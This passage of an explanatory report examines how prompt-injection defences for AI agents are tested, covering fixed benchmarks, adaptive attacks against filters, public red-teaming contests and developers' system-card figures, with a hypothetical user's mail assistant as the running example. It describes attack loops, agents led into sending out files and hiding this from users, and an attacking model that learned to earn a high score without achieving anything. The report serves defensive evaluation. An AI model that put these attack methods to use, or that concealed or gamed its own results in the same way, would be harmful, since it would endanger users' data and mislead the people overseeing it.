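The independence formula isn't a reliable substitute for running those attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These attacks were adaptive, but they illustrate the arithmetic. Assuming each attempt has an independent 4.7% chance of success, the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The prediction is close at ten but much too high at a hundred, probably because attacks succeed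 quickly in some cases and almost never in others.

Averages can hide weak cases. Suppose that 27 of AgentDojo's 629 cases succeed, a rate of 4.3%. All 27 could involve one goal, such as emailing a security code, or each of the 27 goals could account for one. If a goal counts as reached when any of its cases succeeds, the rate per goal would be under 4% in the first scenario and 100% in the second. But the first is worse if the attacker only cares about the security code.

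The rate per attacker is the share of attackers who get what they want within their budget. A fixed list of cases can't measure it, because it depends on how many tries attackers have and whether they share what works. If someone posts a successful text online, almost every attacker with that goal may succeed, even though the rate per attempt across the original test hasn't changed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft Research, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates a probability, which is defined only once the attacks, the attacker's resources and what counts as success are specified. They liken careless comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Comparing one vendor's attack success rate on the first try with a competitor's rate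 for the best of ten tries is the same mistake.

### Leaked tests, old attacks and toy tools

AgentDojo has been public since June 2024, so developers may have trained newer models and classifiers on its cases, deliberately or by accident. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried to rule this out by running their Sanitizer on older models whose training data ended before AgentDojo appeared. Attack success stayed near zero, which is good evidence that the Sanitizer hadn't just memorised the cases. A vendor using a 2026 model can't easily repeat this check.

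*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports, in a note to its comparison, an overlap between training and test data of at least 27.1% for a set of Russian injections and 21.3% for a set of safety prompts. Disclosing the overlap is much better than hiding it, but a buyer should give more weight to scores on cases the vendor's developers couldn't have seen.

Attacks in a fixed set also become outdated. InjecAgent, another public test, has a plain version of each attack and an "enhanced" one. Against an undefended GPT-4o, the plain attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time and the enhanced ones only 3.8%, perhaps because the enhanced ones looked too obviously malicious. A defence that scores well against old attacks can also fail against newly worded ones. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, the standard attack succeeded about 8% of the time against the defence PromptArmor. With seven newer templates, which Bhagwatkar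 and colleagues had written to fool filters in general, the total success rate rose to about 72%.

Simulated tools can also make an agent look more useful or less safe than it is. In Agent Security Bench, tools return canned answers whatever the agent asks for, and the scoring only checks which tools it called. Some models got perfect usefulness scores by calling every available tool. The benchmark also added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. AgentDojo is more realistic, but an agent that behaves well with 11 simulated banking tools may still go wrong in a company with hundreds of real ones.

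### Running the same test after every change

Because its cases stay the same, a static test is weak evidence of defence against new attacks, but it is useful for maintenance. A vendor can run it before and after a change and compare the results case by case. If Dana's assistant passed all 629 cases on Monday and failed 20 on Tuesday, the engineers should stop the release and find out why, even if those cases don't represent real attackers. One unexpected failure is enough to show a decline in deterministic rules, but with a model the vendor may need several runs to separate a real decline from ordinary variation.

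Such checks matter because newer versions aren't always better. In the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 71% of the English injection prompts, while the larger and newer Llama Guard 4 caught 66%. The results from Sakib and colleagues imply a more serious problem, which is that an upgrade can stop one kind of attack while making another more successful. If a vendor replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, the success rate of attacks through tool outputs would fall from 54.9% to zero, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions would rise from 6.8% to about 29%. The vendor would miss that rise unless its tests included attacks through tool descriptions.

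A vendor doesn't have to build its own test software, because AgentDojo's code is public. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is a US government version that researchers can run in a standard testing framework. The vendor should record which version it used, since the main test has grown from 629 to 949 cases and percentages from the old and new versions aren't directly comparable. It should also add to the test every attack that gets through in real use, along with enough ordinary tasks to show whether an update has started blocking Dana's invoices.

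## Attacks built against the defence being tested

A fixed test uses attacks written by people who had never seen the guardrail being tested. But someone who wants Dana's payroll file can send an email, see it fail and write a different one. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises based on how the particular defence works or responds. If the testers try hard, a test with adaptive attacks gives much better evidence of resistance than a fixed test, and defences usually do much worse in it.

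### Why testers assume the attacker knows the design

Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed systems on the assumption that an attacker knows everything about them except the key. The same assumption suits Dana's vendor, because anyone can open an account, read the help pages and send poisoned emails to a test mailbox. Some injection classifiers, including PIGuard, are open source, so an attacker can also test attacks on them in private. The vendor also has to choose its defence before the attacker writes the email.

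Keeping a defence's design secret can still help a little. MELON, a research defence, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from injected text, and MELON raises an alarm. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked MELON with and without knowledge of how it works. On one open model, attackers achieved 76% of their goals when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% when they had its paper and code.

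### Propose, observe, score, revise

Adaptive attacks generally repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes a text, observes what the system does with it, scores the result and revises the text. An attacker with a practice mailbox might find that a notice has replaced the email, which means a filter caught it, or that the email got through and the assistant ignored it. Either result helps the attacker plan the next attempt.

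A person can write attacks against a particular defence by hand, but a program can keep trying for hours without a break. Some programs use a language model to rewrite the most promising attacks. Others train an attacking model by rewarding it when it succeeds, and still others use the target model's internal calculations to choose the words.

Ma and colleagues, who built AutoDojo, an adaptive version of the AgentDojo test, define the score of an injected text $x$ as

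$$S_C(x) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case } c],$$

where $C$ is a set of user requests that all lead the agent to read that text. If Dana's colleagues make 20 different requests that involve the supplier's email, and the assistant sends off the payroll file in seven of them, the email scores seven. The attacker keeps the texts with the highest scores and works from those.

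To interpret the result, a reader needs to know what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback each attempt gave, how many attempts there were, and what counted as success. The attacker's knowledge can range from nothing to *white-box* access, which means having the model's parameters and being able to observe its internal calculations. Feedback can be as detailed as a filter's numerical confidence score or as limited as whether a payroll file arrives.

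The number of attempts can include rehearsals as well as live attacks. An attacker could make 800 attempts on a practice account and then send Dana a single email. If the vendor limited how many messages a stranger could send her, the attacker could still rehearse as much as before.

The attack's goal can make a test much easier or harder. Getting a chatbot to print a certain word is much easier than getting an agent to find a file and mail it out. Writing one text that works whatever the user asks is also harder than writing one for a request known in advance.

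### Twelve defences and up to 800 attempts

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some add warnings or markers to the model's instructions, some train the model on known attacks, some are filters, and two, including MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The team picked the most promising attack for each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

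The attacker's goal differed between defences. Two of the 12 were purely jailbreak defences. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case, but the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The results most relevant to Dana come from 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel settings. For each pair, one language model wrote new attack texts, eight at a time, and another scored them from 1 to 10. When the defence was a filter, the attacker also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The search ran for at most 800 attempts. In the table, the adaptive rate is the share of pairs in which at least one attempt worked.

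| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks the data) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
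| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The standard attack almost never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a guardrail, as was the case with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the fixed tests. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the pairs.

Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, let the attacker reach 56% of goals on GPT-5 Mini. That looks like 44% protection, but the attack failed in 25% of pairs without any defence, so the filter can claim only 19 points of the difference. With 80 pairs, a rate near 75% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so Protect AI's 81% doesn't show that the filter made matters worse. (The testers also left out some goals for that filter.)

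Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences that only change the prompt offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is fair for Gemini but too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the rate from 75% to 47%. They expect a bigger budget to raise the GPT-5 Mini figures, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Some of the tests combined two defences. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist injection. With the PIGuard filter in front of it, the attacker achieved 64% of its goals, compared with 61% when PIGuard was in front of the ordinary Llama. Using the trained model did not measurably reduce the attacker's success rate, but it raised the median number of attempts before a success from 45 to 93.

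The team left out systems that settle on a plan before reading any outside text, because the attack could hardly ever work on them in these scenarios. These systems limit what a misled agent can do and belong with the controls outside the model.

### What the human contest added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 entrants. Each of the 40 challenges had one user task, one attacker's goal and one model, and some also had a defence. Nobody told the entrants which ones did. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which an attacker writing to Dana couldn't do.

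At least one entrant succeeded at each challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search also tried. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of them might be working on a scenario, while the search had one run at each. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search therefore did about as well as a dedicated contestant, but much worse than the contestants as a group.

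The contest's success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on than with it off. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because the same people had improved by the time they got to the defended one, rather than because the filter helped the attackers. Somebody also won a few challenges in which the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0%.

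### The same filter against a cheaper attacker

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of help. AutoDojo gives its attacker less. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running, or whether there is one. It starts from attacks that other researchers had already published and gets six rounds to revise them, learning only how many times each attack text succeeded. It also has to find one text that works across many different user requests.

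This attacker still succeeded much more often than the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini. The success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a model that rewrites tool results to remove instructions, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. These are shares of 389 test cases in the bank, Slack and travel settings. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded against PIGuard in only 4.6% of cases. The other systems in the study, which restrict the agent's actions, mostly resisted the attack better than the filters.

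More rounds helped the attacker only slightly. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the overall success rate was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after 12. The rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model richer feedback, telling it why each text had failed and showing it PIGuard's internal scores. The model had begun to write texts that got past the filter but that the agent ignored.

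PIGuard therefore has at least four published attack success rates that a vendor could truthfully quote: 0.0% from the fixed test, 4.6% and 28.0% from AutoDojo, and 71% from Nasr and colleagues. The last is much higher partly because Nasr's attacker could write a new text for each pair and needed only one success in 800 attempts, while AutoDojo measures how often its best text works across everybody's requests. The agent models and some of the tasks also differed, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method from a 14-model study that isolates variables, which is the right way to separate these effects.

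The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attack program used. The success rate it measures is always a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same budget as their own, AutoDojo. Against PIGuard, the best of the four succeeded 18.1% of the time and AutoDojo 28.0%. A vendor that had tried only the older programs would have run a real adaptive test and still underestimated the risk by at least a third.

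### Attackers who read the model or the code

In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker white-box access and got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. According to Ma and colleagues, the attacks were four variants of a method that uses the model's internal calculations to choose tokens, and most of the defences were of simpler kinds, such as prompts and filters. An outsider can't get such access to a commercial model whose developer keeps the parameters private, so the result is good evidence that these defences have weaknesses, but weaker evidence that an outsider would find them.

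Reading a defence's code is a more ordinary kind of access, and it no longer takes much skill. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers had AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defences, DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants worked out the hidden prompts and assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. That is the largest increase, so it is weak evidence of how each defence did on average.

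DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and uses a language model to check departures from the plan. AutoDojo's attacker, which couldn't see any code, raised the attack success rate against DRIFT only from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. The two studies used different tests, so the gap between their results may have several causes. Still, a vendor that had tested a similar system only against attackers without access to its code should want to know how often an attacker with access would succeed.

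### An output filter with no recorded leaks

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how well defences hold up under sustained attack. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a chatbot's instructions and had a second model try to talk the chatbot into revealing them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds. The attacks were direct injections, and both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with safety filters off. The team ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

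After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked respectable. In longer runs, all five defences that worked alone and relied on prompts or input checks failed. The input checks, a list of patterns plus a model acting as a classifier, failed by round 39. The most durable defence, which stated the security rules before and after the rest of the prompt, lasted until round 277. Its worst leak in the first 25 rounds scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its final one scored 0.95. The breaks came suddenly, after long stretches in which the attacker seemed to make no progress. A vendor that stops testing because the last hundred attempts failed may therefore be stopping just before a break.

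Only output filtering held. It is a rule in ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. The smaller number fits either of the two configurations with the filter, at three runs each.)

That perfect score was close to guaranteed. The filter removes replies that contain exact pieces of the instructions, and the scoring program counts only exact pieces as leaks. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in reworded or encoded form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded a success for the defence. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both programs. It also affected the attacks, because the attacker learned from the scores. An attempt that got an encoded secret past the filter would have scored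 zero, giving the attacker no reason to build on it.

The study understates how well layered defences did. With the output filter removed and all the other defences combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst scored 0.10. Each secret adds 0.30 to the score, so none of those leaks can have contained a whole secret. The same defences had all failed when used alone. The scorer could have missed encoded secrets here too, but this is some of the better evidence that combining defences makes an attacker's job harder.

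Deep and colleagues also tested three undefended models with their normal safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude's slower result could mean that it defends well, attacks poorly or both. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product by name.

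The bigger limitation for Dana's assistant is the goal. A rule can search for a token because its exact form is known in advance. The harm in Dana's case is an email with an attachment, which the assistant sends through a tool before it writes any reply for the output filter to inspect. A similar rule for outgoing mail could block a known file, but no list of strings covers every harmful thing an assistant might do with a mailbox.

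### From research defences to commercial pipelines

Most of these defences are research projects or free classifiers, and the testers usually attacked them one at a time. Model Armor is a commercial product, but it is a single filter, not a whole assistant. None of these studies measured how often an adaptive attacker gets through a complete commercial pipeline like the one Dana's vendor advertises, with checks on every dispatch and every internal model call.

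The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports that researchers successfully attacked commercial browser and coding agents, including Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex. A working attack disproves a claim that a product can't fail, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

The results from separate layers don't show how well a full pipeline would do. It might do much better, because the attacker's text has to get past several checks and still steer the agent. AutoDojo's attacker struggled to do both when it concentrated on the filter. The combined defences in the study by Deep and colleagues also held up better than their individual parts. However, MetaSecAlign and PIGuard together were no better than PIGuard with an ordinary model.

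### A weak adaptive test, and how to recognise it

It isn't enough for a vendor to say that it ran an adaptive test. *GuardrailAgent*, a jailbreak defence, is a useful case because its developers published their adaptive test in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. The system compares each incoming prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, then with summaries of known jailbreak strategies, and finally checks the model's answer. The paper assumes a "powerful and unconstrained adversary", but the adversary in the test was much weaker.

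In one part of the test, the developers added five standard injection phrases to the ends of jailbreak prompts to try to confuse the system's input checker. These phrases came from earlier research and stayed the same whatever the defence did, so this was a fixed test. The most effective phrase lowered the detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9%, roughly doubling the share of missed prompts from 6.9% to 14.1%. The developers attribute the drop to the added text distorting the original prompts, and say that nothing reliably manipulated the checker's decisions. That may be true, but the missed prompts get past the filter either way. The developers don't report how many of them would still have worked on the target model.

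In the other part, a language model swapped words for synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until the prompt no longer resembled anything in the store of known jailbreaks. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the store, 48 got past the whole input check, and 20 (1.4%) jailbroke the target. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time, more than three times as often as the reworded ones.

An adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as the fixed attack it started from, since the attacker can always fall back on the original. When it does worse, the test has mostly measured how badly the attacker performed. Here the cause is easy to find. The loop rewarded prompts for evading one component and stopped as soon as they had done so, without checking whether they still got past the other components or still worked on the model. AutoDojo's attacker lost ground for a similar reason when it received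 PIGuard's scores, but Ma and colleagues kept the stronger version for their main results. (In a few of their comparisons the adaptive attack also does worse than the standard one. They had required every new text to differ from the ones they started with, and they say so.)

A stronger test of GuardrailAgent would have given the attacking program the paper, shown it the system's final decision and the target's answer after every attempt, and rewarded it only for complete jailbreaks. The developers had a hint that this might matter, because an existing method called PAIR, which refines its prompts using feedback from the target model but not from GuardrailAgent, already got 23% to 30% of its prompts past both checks. The developers chose older, poorly protected target models so that the guardrail would have to stop the attacks. That is reasonable for comparing guardrails, but it makes the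 final success rates hard to apply to a current product.

A good test also needs a range of attacks. According to Help Net Security's report on the PIPETTE research, automated tools tend to find one trick and reword it thousands of times. Their checks for variety measured differences in wording, and one tool satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers retrained a small model separately on the attacks from each of two tools. Attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult test cases against the version trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other. A vendor that advertises thousands of blocked attacks should therefore say how many different techniques they represent.

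Evaluators also have to check that attacks scored as successful really worked. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model sometimes learned to earn a high score without achieving anything, so they reviewed the successful attacks by hand. Deep and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their scorer could miss real leaks. For tests on agents, it's best to check what happened in the simulated mailbox or bank account, as AgentDojo does.

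Finally, the testers have to want the defence to fail. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Failing to break a defence is useful evidence only if the attackers knew its design, got useful feedback, had enough attempts for their progress to level off, and used a method that works when the defence is switched off. Developers can test their own product this way, but they have an obvious reason to stop early.

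### Whether the attacker's budget is realistic

Vendors can fairly reply that Dana's company isn't defending against OpenAI's and Google's security researchers. Most attackers have little time and can choose easier victims. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and Forcepoint, a security company, searched the public web for injections and found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Many of the instructions they found were pranks or harmless. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. If a guardrail stops those attackers and makes the rest work ten times harder, the company is better off.

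This is a good reason to buy a guardrail, but it doesn't support a claim of top-tier resistance. The attackers in these studies had limited means. AutoDojo's attacker had six rounds and no inside knowledge. In the 800-attempt search, a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 attempts with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, which also kept the attacker from achieving 29% of its goals. But a program can make 46 attempts in an evening. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a large loss for that much delay.

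The cost per victim can also be far lower than the cost of developing the attack. AutoDojo's attacker looks for a text that works across many users' requests, so somebody who found one that worked against a popular assistant could send it to every company that uses the product. The evidence about real attackers covers public web pages, not private inboxes, and it is already changing. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

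In these studies, nobody monitored the programs' attacks or changed the defences in response. A vendor that monitors its accounts might notice hundreds of similar poisoned emails arriving in one practice mailbox, close the account and add the texts to its filter. That would make attacks harder in a way these tests can't measure, though only for attackers who rehearse on the vendor's own service. To show how much monitoring helps, a vendor could have its testers attack the monitored service and report how many attempts they made before somebody stopped them.

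Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. That is the right standard for encryption, but a company may reasonably accept less for an assistant that only summarises newsletters. If an assistant can email the payroll file, a day of computing costs little compared with what the file is worth to a thief. If the vendor publishes the budget used in the attack beside the result, the buyer can judge whether its own likely attackers would spend as much.

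## Human red teams, public contests and developers' own reports

An attacking program mostly reworks ideas that somebody has already had, while a person sometimes has a new one. That is the main reason companies still pay for human *red teaming*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public contest with 464 entrants. One of them came up with a template that worked, with small changes in wording, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a company had hired ten of the entrants at random for a private test, it would have had about a 2% chance of including that person. (Companies don't hire at random, of course, and somebody else might have found the trick later.)

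Automated attackers are catching up with human red teamers. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the entrants as a group beat an automated search, but OpenAI has since trained a much stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that existing ways of red teaming don't scale. GPT-Red learns by playing against defending models. It earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their task.

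Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the Dziemian contest, while human red teamers had succeeded in only a small share of them. The comparison is unfair to the humans, because GPT-5.1 was added to the contest halfway through and received fewer attempts than any other model. Still, 84% is a high rate for scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

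Human and automated attackers also find some of the same weaknesses. The contestants' most successful technique was to forge the model's reasoning, and an early version of GPT-Red found a similar method.

### How a contest works

The three-week contest ran on the website of Gray Swan, a security company, and had $40,000 in prizes. The targets were 13 models from nine developers. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that entrants wouldn't all attack the most famous one.

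Each scenario specified a user's task, where the attacker's text would appear, and a harmful action the attacker had to make the AI take. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled part of a marketing email and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Other scenarios involved coding agents and agents that operated a computer through screenshots.

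Entrants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action the agent had to take. They could try an attack, watch the response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. Ordinary code then checked whether the agent had taken the action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's final reply, and the attack counted only if the reply gave the user no sign of what had happened.

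Afterwards, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on an open model from Alibaba but not on any of the closed models. This approach is a good answer to vendors who say they can't publish results without helping attackers.

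### What the entrants achieved

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. This means 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions, succeeded. They used the lower figure, which makes sense because entrants submitted only the attacks they thought had worked.

Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final results, at least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Claude in 13. Robustness depended more on who made the model than on how capable it was.

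These rates understate some kinds of harm because they count only attacks that stayed hidden. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly half of those didn't count because its reply failed to conceal the attack. Dana would be better off if the summary mentioned the stolen payroll file, but the file would still have been stolen.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, because real attackers know much less about the conversation. But the rates average in everyone's clumsy first tries, so a skilled attacker with the same information should do better. The rates are safer to use for comparing models than as a limit on the risk to Dana's company.

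The contest also showed that the source of a vendor's test attacks matters. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that tests its assistant with attacks collected from weak models may therefore get a very good score that is little evidence of how well the assistant would resist a strong attacker.

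### A contest against defended targets

Microsoft's contest is closer to Dana's situation. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated mail assistant with named defences. A contest against an undefended model mainly measures the model, but this design also tests what the guardrails add, which a buyer of guardrails needs to know. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest into a public dataset, so anyone can now replay the published attacks as a fixed test.

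Attacks from contests go out of date. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which entrants could attack agents as the user, over several messages. In the paper's example, a user persuades a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Gray Swan and the UK institute built the ART benchmark from that contest. Anthropic has since stopped reporting ART scores because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

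Gray Swan therefore repeats the indirect-injection contest with new scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the contest ran in late 2025 and five more times by August 2026.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can send several messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.1% and 73.3%. Cisco calls these attacks prompt injection, but its categories include hate speech, so many were probably jailbreaks. An attacker who emails a stranger can have such a conversation only if the stranger's AI assistant replies.

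### The developers' figures

Developers publish their own test results in a *system card*, a safety report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives prompt-injection results for several settings in which the model works, such as a browser or a coding tool. Some tests compare results with and without *probes*, Anthropic's checks on tool results.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a newer model as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. Cross writes for a small trade site, so a buyer should check those numbers against OpenAI's own documents. Google's model card for the Gemini 3 series had no injection test, according to a VentureBeat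 comparison.

The Opus 5 results in the table are for the model with extended thinking on.

| Model and surface | Attempts allowed | Source of the attacks | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mixed agent tasks | 1 or 15 | Contest entrants, replayed | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same tasks | 1 or 15 | The same attacks | 3.1% and 20.0% on the public service, which may include safeguards | See previous column |
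| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Gray Swan's program, Shade, trained on earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 per scenario | Shade, trained on the test cases | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 per scenario | Professional red teamers | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |
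| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injection | Not reported | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts, safeguards not reported | See previous column |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | Not reported | Not reported | 2.87% failure, safeguards not reported | See previous column |
| Gemini 3 series | No test in the model card | | | |

Only the first two rows allow a reasonable comparison between companies, because both models faced the same attacks. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic ran the test and had an interest in the outcome, but any safeguards on OpenAI's public service would have improved OpenAI's result. Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because the contestants had developed their attacks partly on that model.

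The table can't be used to rank Opus 5's three surfaces. The browser looks more than six times as vulnerable as coding per attempt, but coding looks worse per scenario, with at least one attack succeeding in 33% of scenarios compared with 9% for the browser. Neither comparison is fair, because the attacker had 200 tries at each coding scenario and only ten at each browser scenario.

Anthropic presents all three as tests against adaptive attackers, but this is only partly true of the coding test. Shade had practised on earlier models before Anthropic ran it on Opus 5. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself might do considerably better. The computer-use test was more demanding in this respect, but it had only 14 scenarios. All the successful attacks came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time without probes.

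### Reading the zero

The browser result with safeguards is the most impressive in the table. This configuration, auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. It also reduced successful attacks on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, so the safeguards provided much of the protection in this test.

Even so, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the true share of scenarios vulnerable within ten attempts could be as high as 2.3%. Anthropic compares auto mode against a baseline with no safeguards, but Claude Cowork, the product it tested, always runs the probes. The table therefore doesn't show how much protection users have with auto mode off. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate with the injection results.

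Anthropic says its two layers fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. This is plausible given the design, but Anthropic can't establish it by testing the two layers together. It would have to publish which attacks each layer missed on its own, as Yang did for judges and pattern lists.

Comparing system cards from different months is also risky. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts. In computer use with extended thinking, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 when safeguards were added. In the later Opus 5 card, the coding attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in at least 23 of 40 scenarios. Opus 4.8 may have been worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks while coding, but a harder test would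 also explain the difference.

The table will also soon be out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also reports that the new model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models.

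None of these rows describes Dana's assistant, which has its own instructions, tools, sub-agents and guardrails. Even if her vendor built it on one of these models, a system card is evidence only about the model.

### Governments and bug bounties

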